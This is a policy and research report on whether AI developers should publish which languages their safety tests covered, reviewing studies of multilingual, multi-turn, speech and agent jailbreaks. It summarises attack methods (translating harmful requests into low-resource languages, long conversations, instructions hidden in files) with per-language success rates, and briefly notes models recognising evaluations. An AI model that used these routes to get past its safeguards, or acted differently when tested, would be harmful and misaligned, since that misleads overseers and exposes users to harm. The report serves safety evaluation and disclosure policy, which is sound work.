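The main argument against publishing coverage lists is that attackers would learn which languages a developer left out, which they wouldn't if only an authority read the test reports. Critics can also argue that full testing costs too much, that lists reward token tests and soon go out of date, and that developers may respond by dropping languages. Few of these objections seem to have been published as arguments against coverage lists. The closest sources are about software flaws, AI research and tests for biological weapons.

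### Helping attackers choose a language

A coverage list helps attackers most against the most thorough developers, because it points to the few gaps in their testing. Suppose a developer declares that it tested its bioweapons filter in 28 of its 30 supported languages, all except Hausa and Tamil. An attacker who reads this can start with those two. The invented developer from earlier sections, which tested only nine of 90 combinations of language and modality, would give away much less, because an attacker would still have 81 to choose from.

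*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers the best theoretical support for the objection. It examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In their framework, the answer depends largely on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can fix the weakness at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

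Attackers could find most language gaps without a list. Translating a harmful request takes a minute with a free tool, and the model's answer shows whether it will comply. Onuoha and colleagues describe harmful requests in Hausa that a single author wrote, with no other native speaker to check them. Refusal rates were near 90% in English and about 40% in Hausa. A criminal working alone could find the same gap. A list would help only people who can translate a request but would never have thought of trying, and there are probably few of them.

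A critic could answer that each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close the account, so a list that saves 28 attempts helps the attacker somewhat. Some gaps are also harder to find than a missing language, such as a weakness to spoken requests in one dialect or to instructions hidden in a long document.

Whether the developer can fix the gap depends on how it releases the model. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no good remedy except to replace the locks. A developer can change a filter for everyone at once if it runs the model itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even a developer with full control may not know what to change. The Frontier Model Forum notes it is unclear whether failures outside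 English come from the model, the filters around it, or both.

Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with weaknesses outside the developer's product. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. A language gap is at least in the product itself, so their pessimism about AI applies less strongly here.

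### Lessons from software flaws

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker privately and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Attackers with AI now find the same flaws sooner, so secrecy protects users for less time. Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

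If the same reasoning holds for language gaps, hiding them won't delay attackers for long. But both policies still give the maker some weeks to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it, while a coverage list published on release day gives the developer no such time.

Project Zero also has a closer equivalent to a coverage list. Since July 2025 it has named each affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) announced this as a trial and called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed a flaw in Apple's Image Frameworks, reported on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

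The line "Hausa: no safety test" is less alarming than an entry reporting an unnamed flaw in Apple's code, because nobody has confirmed that the model is weak in Hausa. But an attacker can act on it much more easily, since finding the Apple flaw takes skill and anyone can try Hausa at once.

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, the security engineers Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge companies to publish their threat models, which describe what could go wrong with a product and what its designers did about it. If such a document would help attackers, they argue, the product probably has a real weakness that the company should fix. But they accept that publishing a threat model is dangerous when it reveals an unsolved problem, and a list of untested languages may well reveal one.

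Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, also grant that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they criticize companies that rely on hiding it. They think stating what a system doesn't protect against is as important as stating what it does.

### Giving the details only to authorities

A developer doesn't have to publish everything or nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about biology tests into three levels:

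- public, including the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations
- for trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, including detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats
- private, including specific weaknesses of a model, until the developer fixes them or a set period such as 12 months has passed

The Forum's scheme doesn't mention languages. Under it, "we tested only in English" looks like a limitation, which developers should publish, while "the filter fails in Hausa" is a specific weakness, which they should withhold. The Forum also lets developers withhold some normally public items if the results are dangerous enough.

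*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has a similar scale for what outside evaluators should see, from a general list of safeguards to the filters' exact thresholds.

However, Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that a document available only under a non-disclosure agreement is useless to customers who are still comparing products. For everyday harms such as fraud and hate speech, publishing the list seems right because many more people need the warning than would misuse it. But one successful attack on a bioweapons filter could be catastrophic, and hardly any customers choose a chatbot by which languages its bioweapons tests covered. The developer should probably give the list of gaps in those filters only to authorities. The EU code already lets developers leave such details out of their public summaries.

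### The cost of testing every combination

Testing a model in 30 languages and three modalities for ten types of harm means covering 30 × 3 × 10 = 900 combinations. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate. Testing all 900 combinations to that standard would take 269,100 prompts.

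If a native speaker needs one minute to check each prompt, checking them all takes 4,485 hours, or between two and three years of one person's work. A large developer could pay for that, but adding the five further conditions from the earlier example, such as dialect and tool use, would multiply the number of combinations by 32, and it could not realistically pay for that much checking.

| Test plan | Combinations | Prompts | Hours of checking |
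|---|---|---|---|
| Every language, modality and harm type | 900 | 269,100 | 4,485 |
| The same with the five extra conditions | 28,800 | 8,611,200 | 143,520 |
| Languages chosen by risk | 322 | 96,278 | 1,605 |

The last row is an invented plan. The developer tests six languages in all three modalities and for all ten harms, another ten languages only in text, and the remaining 14 only in text and only for the three worst harms. This takes about a third of the work of testing all 900 combinations.

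One minute per prompt is far too little for weapons tests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these tests need people who are fluent in the language and expert in, say, virology. Export controls may restrict who can read the prompts, and every extra translator or translation service is another place dangerous material could leak from.

All this is a good argument against requiring developers to test everything, but a poor one against a declaration, which only requires them to list the tests they ran. Critics can still say that once the gaps are public, customers and politicians will demand that the developer fill them, whatever the cost. That could happen, but the developer could then explain why it chose the languages it did.

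### The Frontier Model Forum's advice on choosing languages

The Forum's brief of July 2026 on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests is the industry's fullest advice on making that choice. It recommends that developers start from the threats they are worried about and then weigh:

- how many people speak a language
- whether the chosen languages cover different language families and scripts
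- how little data exists in the language
- threat activity in the region
- how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage

The Forum suggests three tiers of languages. A small group of priority languages would get full tests of what the model can do, others would get basic tests, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. Tests of whether attackers can get around the safeguards should cover more languages than this. The Forum doesn't say which or how many languages belong in each tier.

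The paper also doesn't recommend that developers publish a coverage list. It recommends that they document the trade-offs in their choice of languages and report results by language, but it doesn't specify who should receive the reports. It also recommends keeping high-risk tests private and leaves disclosure standards for future work. Those standards should combine openness about methods and aggregate results with secrecy about sensitive items. A public list of tested languages would fit that approach, but publishing the failure rate for each language might not. Publishing the reasons for choosing a language might not either, if they revealed where a developer thinks weapons programmes are active.

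When developers choose what to test by risk, they leave some people out on purpose, which makes some kind of declaration more necessary. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the people a test was designed for and the people who use the system. A sound test can still provide no information about users it wasn't designed for. Without a declaration, a Tamil speaker can't tell whether the test was designed for people like her.

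### Token tests

A language can get the same tick on a coverage list whether it was tested with a hundred machine-translated prompts or a thousand prompts by native writers. Hall and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. They know of no good parallel in security research, so the history of software disclosure is little help here.

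In an audit of datasets, Onuoha and colleagues found one whose list of ten African languages hid uneven quality. For both Hausa and Swahili, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs of texts. But on an automatic measure of translation quality, the Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37. The dataset's creators had set the minimum at 70, but they released the Hausa documents anyway and presented all ten languages as comparably covered. None of the audited datasets had a label for self-harm in Hausa, so a developer that relied on them could truthfully list Hausa as covered without having tested any requests about self-harm.

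Lists may also draw effort away from worse problems. When Project Zero consulted software makers about shorter deadlines, some worried that they would fix flaws with a public deadline before more serious ones. Similarly, a developer with a fixed budget might add five easy languages to its list when it would do more good by testing long conversations in a language where it knows the model is weak.

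The details that Onuoha and colleagues want for each language would expose most token tests. An entry such as "Hausa: 100 prompts, machine translation, no native speaker" would not impress readers. A crude test is still better than none. If the translations keep their meaning, 100 prompts are enough to reveal a model that refuses only 40% of harmful requests, though far too few to show that a model is safe.

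A more detailed list would give developers less reason to add languages with minimal work, but it wouldn't prevent misplaced effort, because developers could still favour the problems listed in the table.

### Lists that go out of date

A developer can change a filter overnight without renaming the model. A list published in September may then be wrong because the developer has since fixed a problem in Thai or accidentally weakened refusals in French. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that test prompts leak into training data, after which a good result means less, and it recommends renewing the tests regularly.

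But any update that outdates "tested in eight languages" also outdates "refused 99% of harmful requests", and developers publish refusal rates anyway. A list with a date and a version number at least shows readers how old the evidence is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording both with every result, along with any safeguards that outsiders can observe and whether anyone has reproduced the result since the provider's last update.

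Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest revising a public threat model when the product gets new features, after a security incident, and regularly, such as once a year. A year is too long for AI models, because Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. But rerunning old tests takes fairly little work. The invented developer's nine tests contain 4,600 prompts, which software could send to each new version. Native speakers would then need to read only a sample of the answers and any that had got worse. If the developer skipped the rerun, it could write "results from version 2.1, not repeated".

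It is harder to decide which small changes should count as an update. A developer that adjusts its filters every day can't issue a new declaration each time, but a rule that covers only new model versions would miss some changes that matter.

### Dropping languages from the list

A developer that has to mark Hausa as untested can test the model in Hausa, accept the mark, or remove Hausa from its supported languages. Removing it is the easiest option. People will keep using the model in Hausa, but the developer will have less reason to fix problems they report. If the declaration covers only supported languages, it will also no longer show that Hausa is untested.

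Nobody seems to have measured whether declarations have this effect, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Some of the software makers that Project Zero consulted feared that companies facing an impossible deadline would stop trying to meet it. Onuoha and colleagues worry that people will misuse their audit to argue that datasets in low-resource languages aren't worth building.

On the other side, Meta tied "supported" to safety thresholds in its Llama 3.1 model card and still supported more languages in Llama 4, 12 instead of eight. This is weak evidence about a legal duty, because it comes from one company following its own policy, with no law to penalise gaps. Developers are also under some pressure to add languages. The Frontier Model Forum cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, whose signatories recognised the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for tests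 in under-represented languages.

Regulators can reduce developers' incentive to withdraw a language by accepting "supported, safety not tested" without penalty. They could also require the declaration to cover any language that many customers use, even if the developer doesn't call it supported. Project Zero shortened its deadlines in stages, and a disclosure law could similarly require a simple list in the first year and test details later. Some business customers would still avoid an untested language, so some developers might still drop it.

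### Sorting the objections

| Objection | Counts mainly against | Change that would meet most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn where to try | A public declaration | Give gaps in safeguards against catastrophic misuse only to authorities |
| Full testing costs too much | Any declaration that comes with a duty to test | Require a record of tests, not more tests |
| Token tests earn a tick | A bare list | Add the number, origin and checking of prompts |
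| Lists go out of date | Any declaration | Add the version and date, and mark results that the developer hasn't repeated |
| Developers drop languages | A public declaration, especially with penalties for gaps | Accept "supported, safety not tested" |

Cost and staleness are as much a problem for a confidential file as for a public list, so anyone who opposes publication on those grounds also has to oppose the European approach of confidential files.

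The changes in the table can also conflict. A fuller declaration discourages tests done only for show, but if it includes results, it gives attackers better information. The invented model's 9% unsafe-response rate in Swahili is more useful to them than knowing that nobody tested Hausa. A developer could publish the size and origin of the Swahili test at release and withhold the unsafe-response rate for a fixed period while it works on the problem. Customers would lack the most useful number during that period, so it should be short.

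## Whether safety carries over to untested languages, modalities and kinds of input

A coverage declaration would add little if safety results carried over from one condition to another. For example, if a model that refused 99% of harmful requests in typed English also refused about 99% in spoken Hausa, nobody would need to know that the developer had tested only English text.

Research since 2023 shows that safety does not always carry over to untested languages, modalities and kinds of input, and that models are not always least safe in the languages with the least data. Some recent models are less safe in English than in Bengali. In one study, every model gave harmful answers more often in long English conversations than in response to single requests in isiZulu.

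### What researchers found in 2023

Two papers from October 2023 showed how unevenly the models of the time behaved. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that researchers still use. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Deng and colleagues started with 315 unsafe English prompts and had native speakers translate them into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They sent the prompts to models both on their own and with an English jailbreak instruction attached. Onuoha and colleagues report that models were about three times as vulnerable in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

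*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 13 languages, four of which were low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). Translating a harmful request into these four languages worked about as well as much more elaborate jailbreaks. Yong and colleagues estimated that languages with as little data as these make up close to 94% of the world's languages and have around 1.2 billion speakers.

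The two teams defined "low-resource" differently, so Bengali was low-resource for Deng and colleagues but mid-resource for Yong and colleagues. Onuoha and colleagues put Swahili in the middle tier, although its share of web text would make it low-resource by Deng and colleagues' rule. A regulator that told developers to "test the low-resource languages" would therefore have to list which languages it meant.

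### Single requests and long conversations

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, checked whether the weakness persisted in seven later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used Google Translate to put harmful prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and kept only the best translations, which left 47 single requests from MultiJail and 55 conversations. The researchers read and labelled the answers themselves.

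Single requests mostly failed to draw harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant, and 47 prompts could easily be too few to detect a modest gap.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, but don't specify which of the two original settings that figure came from. It was probably the one with the jailbreak instruction attached, whereas Marx and Dunaiski sent the requests alone. If so, the drop from 83% to 13% or less exaggerates how much developers have improved, though the new rates are still low.

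Conversations with several turns worked far better.

| Language | Harmful-response rate, least to most vulnerable model | Average with automated prompts | Average with human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% to 83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% to 78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8% to 70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% to 58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% to 58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

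The Swahili figures that Onuoha and colleagues cite as evidence that low-resource languages remain exposed, "roughly 42% to 71%", are lower than the English ones. The weakness is in long conversations generally, not just those in Swahili. The comparison can't show that Swahili is safer, because the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, which somewhat raises the English figures.

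The low rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu are not reassuring either. Models often replied to the machine-translated prompts with gibberish or something irrelevant. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and adapted their later messages to the replies, the rates rose by 12 to 13 percentage points. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether an attack works. But the rate in English, which needed no translation, also rose by 15 points with human attackers. The human attackers also tested only three models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had resisted best, while the automated averages appear to include all seven. The increase is probably due partly to better translation and partly to human persistence.

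The results also depended heavily on each speaker's skill. One isiZulu speaker got harmful answers in 29% of conversations and another in 79%, so a developer that hires one native speaker to attack its model could get either result.

For these seven models, testing single requests in all five languages would have missed much more than testing only long conversations in English. These models are from 2024 or 2025, but Anthropic's child safety results for Fable 5.1 were much worse in long conversations than for single requests, which suggests that newer models still have a similar gap.

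### Models that are less safe in English

The largest study of this question is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford University team tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each at up to four settings for how random its answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent all 3,150 MultiJail prompts, 315 in each of ten languages, to each configuration ten times and collected about 1.9 million responses. Most of the models were small and fast, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

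An unsafe answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be weak in every language, the request may be hard to refuse in any language, or Swahili itself may cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that examiners use to tell a weak student from a hard question. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

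The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, how good the model is at refusing in general
- δ, how much better or worse that model is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to refuse in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes requests in general
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

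In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. An invented model with θ = 2 would therefore answer a request with β = 0 and α = 1 safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a γ of 0.5 and this request adds a τ of 1.5, the bracket falls to zero and the probability to 50%. That 50% alone would not show the cause of the drop. Zhang and colleagues could estimate it because they also had results for the same request in nine other languages and for 314 other requests in the same language.

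Most surprisingly, English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

Failure to understand the Bengali requests seems to explain little of Grok's result. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of cases, and removing these changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Requests written in English may also work best in English, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all the models received the same requests and only some did worse in English. Zhang and colleagues don't know the full explanation, but the companies may have trained their models towards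 different balances of helpfulness and caution.

On XSafety, a second test set that covers four of the same languages and six others, English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations. That is the same number as on the first test set, but the models differed. Eight Grok configurations showed this reversal only on the first set, and eight OpenAI configurations showed it only on XSafety. So a developer that finds its model least safe in English on one test set can't assume that the same will be true on another.

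Models were still less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. Requests in these languages were also more likely to be unusually hard to refuse, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. This applied to 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, against 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Many of the worst cases involved theft or weapons, though a few were false alarms from mistranslated prompts. Language and type of harm explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and the rest depended on the individual request.

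Safety carried over better between topics. Models that refused one type of harmful request usually refused the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for most of the differences between models on MultiJail. The evidence was weaker on XSafety. A generally safe model can also do badly on one topic, as Claude Mythos Preview did on illegal and controlled substances.

### Predicting results in a language nobody tested

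Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their formula predicted results in a new language. They left out one language at a time, fitted the formula to the other nine, and predicted the answers in the missing one. The score averaged 0.875 across languages and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910.

The score of 0.875 is the chance that the formula rated a randomly chosen safe answer from the missing language as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Because the score measures ranking, it does not mean that 87.5% of the predictions were right.

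A formula can rank requests accurately by risk and still get the rate of harmful answers badly wrong. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 20% in Hausa. If the riskiest requests in English are also the riskiest in Hausa, the formula could rank them almost perfectly without predicting the tenfold increase. The developer could use the ranking to decide which requests to try first in Hausa, but not to publish a Hausa refusal rate.

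The ranking also used no information about the missing language. The formula scored 0.875 with or without τ, because nobody can estimate a request's extra difficulty in a language without data from it. The prediction used only how safe each model was and how hard each request was in the other languages. Using each model's overall record alone gave 0.701. Part of the 0.875 therefore comes from telling models such as Grok and Claude apart, which doesn't help a developer assessing a single model. Zhang and colleagues also had results in nine languages, much more than a developer that has tested only English would have.

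Competitors' results can help a developer predict how a new family of models will respond to unsafe requests. When Zhang and colleagues removed a whole family instead of a language, the best predictor was a table of how often the other families had refused each request in each language. It scored 0.863, against 0.834 for the formula. If other companies' models keep failing on a certain request in Thai, a new one probably will too, but a developer can only predict this if somebody has published Thai results.

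Results in one language may also help predict results in a related one. NASK, a Polish research institute, trained versions of Meta's Llama models in different ways and measured how often attacks succeeded in several European languages. Across these versions, the success rates in Polish and Czech rose and fell together, as did those in Portuguese and Spanish. A developer that fixes a problem in Spanish may well have reduced it in Portuguese too. But two rates can move together while one stays well above the other, so the developer still doesn't know the Portuguese rate.

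### The joint exercises of the AI safety institutes

Government testers have used human reviewers in each language to compare results across languages. The international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

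In the 2025 language exercise, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, but some languages had only part of the set.

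Reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues keep the models anonymous in the results. Every language came within about 10% to 15% of English, but a gap of that size can mean many more unacceptable answers. If 90% of answers were acceptable in English and 78% in another language, the share of unacceptable answers would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

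The gaps depended on the type of request. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the answers from at least one of the models were acceptable. A developer that tested only low-resource languages would have missed the problems in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of data. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category, so one company's Swahili result is a poor guide to another's.

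Two languages can also have equal scores but different failures. Canadian reviewers found that the models gave unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English, but often to different prompts. A developer that fixed every failure it found in English would still have left failures in Cantonese.

Automated grading nearly hid some of this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short account of the exercise, notes that automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts checked them and found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In the full results, the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, usually because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. A developer that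 relies on such a grader may wrongly believe that safety has carried over.

Zhang and colleagues also used an automated grader. Two people checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% and 97% of them, a higher rate than in the institutes' exercise. But they checked only 30 answers per language, and native speakers were available for just three of the languages.

In the institutes' exercise, most languages had few reviewers, and the reported results come from one run per language. The exercise is therefore better evidence that gaps exist than of their exact size.

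*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the later exercise, which tested two models as agents. It covered nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. In each language, the agents received 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely.

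The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. These rates are much lower than in the chat exercise, though the models and topics were different. The agents also failed some tasks through incompetence, such as using a tool incorrectly, so a low pass rate does not measure danger alone.

Seah and colleagues found that English had an advantage in the larger model but not in the smaller one, and they found no consistent ranking of languages across types of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so they don't read much into small differences. A company that wants to deploy an agent in Hindi can't rely on the model's chat results in Hindi or its agent results in English.

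### Speech and images

The best evidence on speech comes from RedVox, for which Savoldi and colleagues had 52 volunteers record harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and add a short typed question. They then gave the requests to eight models. The published results use recordings from the 26 volunteers who agreed to release them.

Across all eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Every model did worse outside English, except Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. Open-weight models accounted for most of the gap. Mistral's Voxtral gave unsafe answers to as many as 28% of requests in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points more than in English. The tests covered only languages with abundant data, so they don't measure how the models would handle spoken Swahili.

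Speech was also riskier than text in most of the open-weight models. Savoldi and colleagues found that between 10% and 44% of spoken requests got unsafe or borderline answers, depending on the model. Phi-4-Multimodal had the highest rate, even though Microsoft had tested its safety on speech in all five RedVox languages.

Savoldi and colleagues sent models the same typed request with and without a recording of silence or background noise. Most of the open-weight models gave more harmful or borderline answers when a recording was attached. A text-only safety test therefore doesn't fully cover typed requests made while a product's microphone is on.

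The proprietary models did much better, with unsafe answers in at most 3.1% of cases. Some of their safe answers were accidental, because OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 misunderstood 9.9% of requests and gave a harmless answer to something the user hadn't asked. If OpenAI improved the model's speech comprehension, some of those answers could become harmful, so an update that makes a voice product more useful is a reason to repeat its safety tests.

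RedVox has no images or video. Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training on text carries over imperfectly to other modalities, but results for speech can't be used to estimate how often it fails on images. Anthropic's figures for Claude Haiku 5.5 are weak evidence of a gap between images and text, because hidden instructions succeeded far more often when the model operated a computer through its screen than when it used other tools. Those settings also differ in other ways, so images may not be the cause.

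### Dialects, accents and mixed languages

Many people write in ways that no standard test set contains. *Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark in 18 languages, compares ordinary translation with three variations: switching between languages, writing a language in another script, and the stilted wording typical of translated text. Each produced a different pattern of failures. The effect of changing the script depended on which script was used, while switching between languages still caused failures even with the languages that have the least data. A good result for Hindi in its usual script therefore doesn't show how a model handles Hindi in Latin letters.

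Reviewers in the institutes' chat exercise saw models give mixed-language answers in every language except English and French, and the models also confused Malay and Cantonese with similar languages. Cantonese shows why "Chinese" is too vague for a coverage list. It differs from Mandarin in grammar and everyday verbs, and the reviewers had to correct machine translations heavily because the software kept switching to Mandarin. They chose the Cantonese of Hong Kong, so their results may not apply to Cantonese speakers elsewhere.

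There is much less evidence on dialects. Yong and colleagues used Modern Standard Arabic, and none of the studies above tested a spoken variety of Arabic. Savoldi and colleagues tested accents by comparing native and non-native speakers of English, and found negligible or statistically insignificant differences in five of the eight models. The largest difference was in gpt-realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often.

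Every inference in this section is weaker if models can recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations in UK government testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that newer models are getting harder to oversee.

### Which gaps a developer can predict

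Existing tests are better at predicting where to look than what a developer will find there.

| Untested condition | What other tests can predict | What the developer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Another language | Which requests are riskiest, and perhaps whether a fix in a related language helped | The unsafe-response rate, and whether it is above or below the English one |
| Another type of harm | Roughly how the model compares with others | Any single topic on which it is weak |
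| Long conversations | More harmful answers than to single requests | How many more |
| Speech | More harmful answers than to text, in most open-weight models | The rate in each language |
| Images and video | Very little | The rate for each type of input |
| Agents | Lower pass rates than in chat | The rate for each type of task and each language |
| Mixed languages, other scripts and dialects | Very little | Each one that many customers use |

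For the hypothetical developer with 30 supported languages, the tests in Spanish and Portuguese give some reason for optimism about Italian but almost none about Hausa. The developer could use its ranking of risky English requests to choose which to translate first, but competitors' results in Hausa, if any exist, would help more. It has even less evidence about spoken Hausa.

The developer should also avoid calling Hausa unsafe when the accurate label is "not tested" or "unknown". The Grok results show that an untested language can be safer than English, so a customer who avoids Hausa because its row is blank may be avoiding the safer language.

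## How much testing justifies calling a language covered

A tick next to a language can mislead customers as easily as a blank row can, because it looks the same whether the testing was cursory or thorough. A developer that wants readers to trust the tick has to publish enough detail about the testing for them to tell which it was.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a developer sends a model n harmful prompts in Hausa and gets no unsafe answers. The true unsafe-response rate, p, may still be above zero, because the developer may have missed the prompts that cause trouble. If the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

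(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

| Prompts, with no unsafe answers | 95% upper bound on the unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

After 30 clean prompts, the developer can't rule out a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in ten.

The number of prompts a developer needs depends on the claim. To show that the rate of unsafe answers is below 5%, it needs 59 prompts if none gets an unsafe answer, 93 if one does and 124 if two do. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 prompts with no unsafe answers. To make either claim separately for self-harm, fraud and hate speech, it needs that many prompts for each category.

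When some answers are unsafe, the developer can report a 95% interval around the unsafe-answer rate. The hypothetical developer with 30 languages got 12 unsafe answers to 300 Indonesian prompts. That rate is 4.0%, under its limit of 5%, but the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit.

Published tests are often smaller than this. The test that found refusal rates near 90% in English and about 40% in Hausa used 14 prompts per language, according to Onuoha and colleagues. If each prompt counted once, the Hausa refusal rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 prompts per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of five other languages. The difference from English is hard to attribute to chance, but the test is much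 too small to rank the other five languages.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published "0%" doesn't establish that there were no unsafe answers unless the developer also gives the number of tests and the rounding rule. One unsafe answer in 300 is 0.33%, which rounds to 0% but raises the upper bound on the true rate from about 1% to 1.6%.

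### Totals that hide a language

Suppose a test has 20,000 prompts, of which 200 are in Hausa, and the model gives unsafe answers to 15% of the Hausa prompts and 1% of the prompts in every other language. The 30 unsafe Hausa answers add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. That rate is 1.14%, so the developer can truthfully report "about 1%". Even if every Hausa answer were unsafe, the overall rate would still be just under 2%.

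*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, has a milder version of this problem. It compares each model's score in English with its score across all four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, where 1 is safest. English accounts for 670 of the 2,680 prompts, so the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49. The comparison doesn't show how those three differed, and if two of them matched English, the third would have scored about 0.17.

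### Related prompts and determined users

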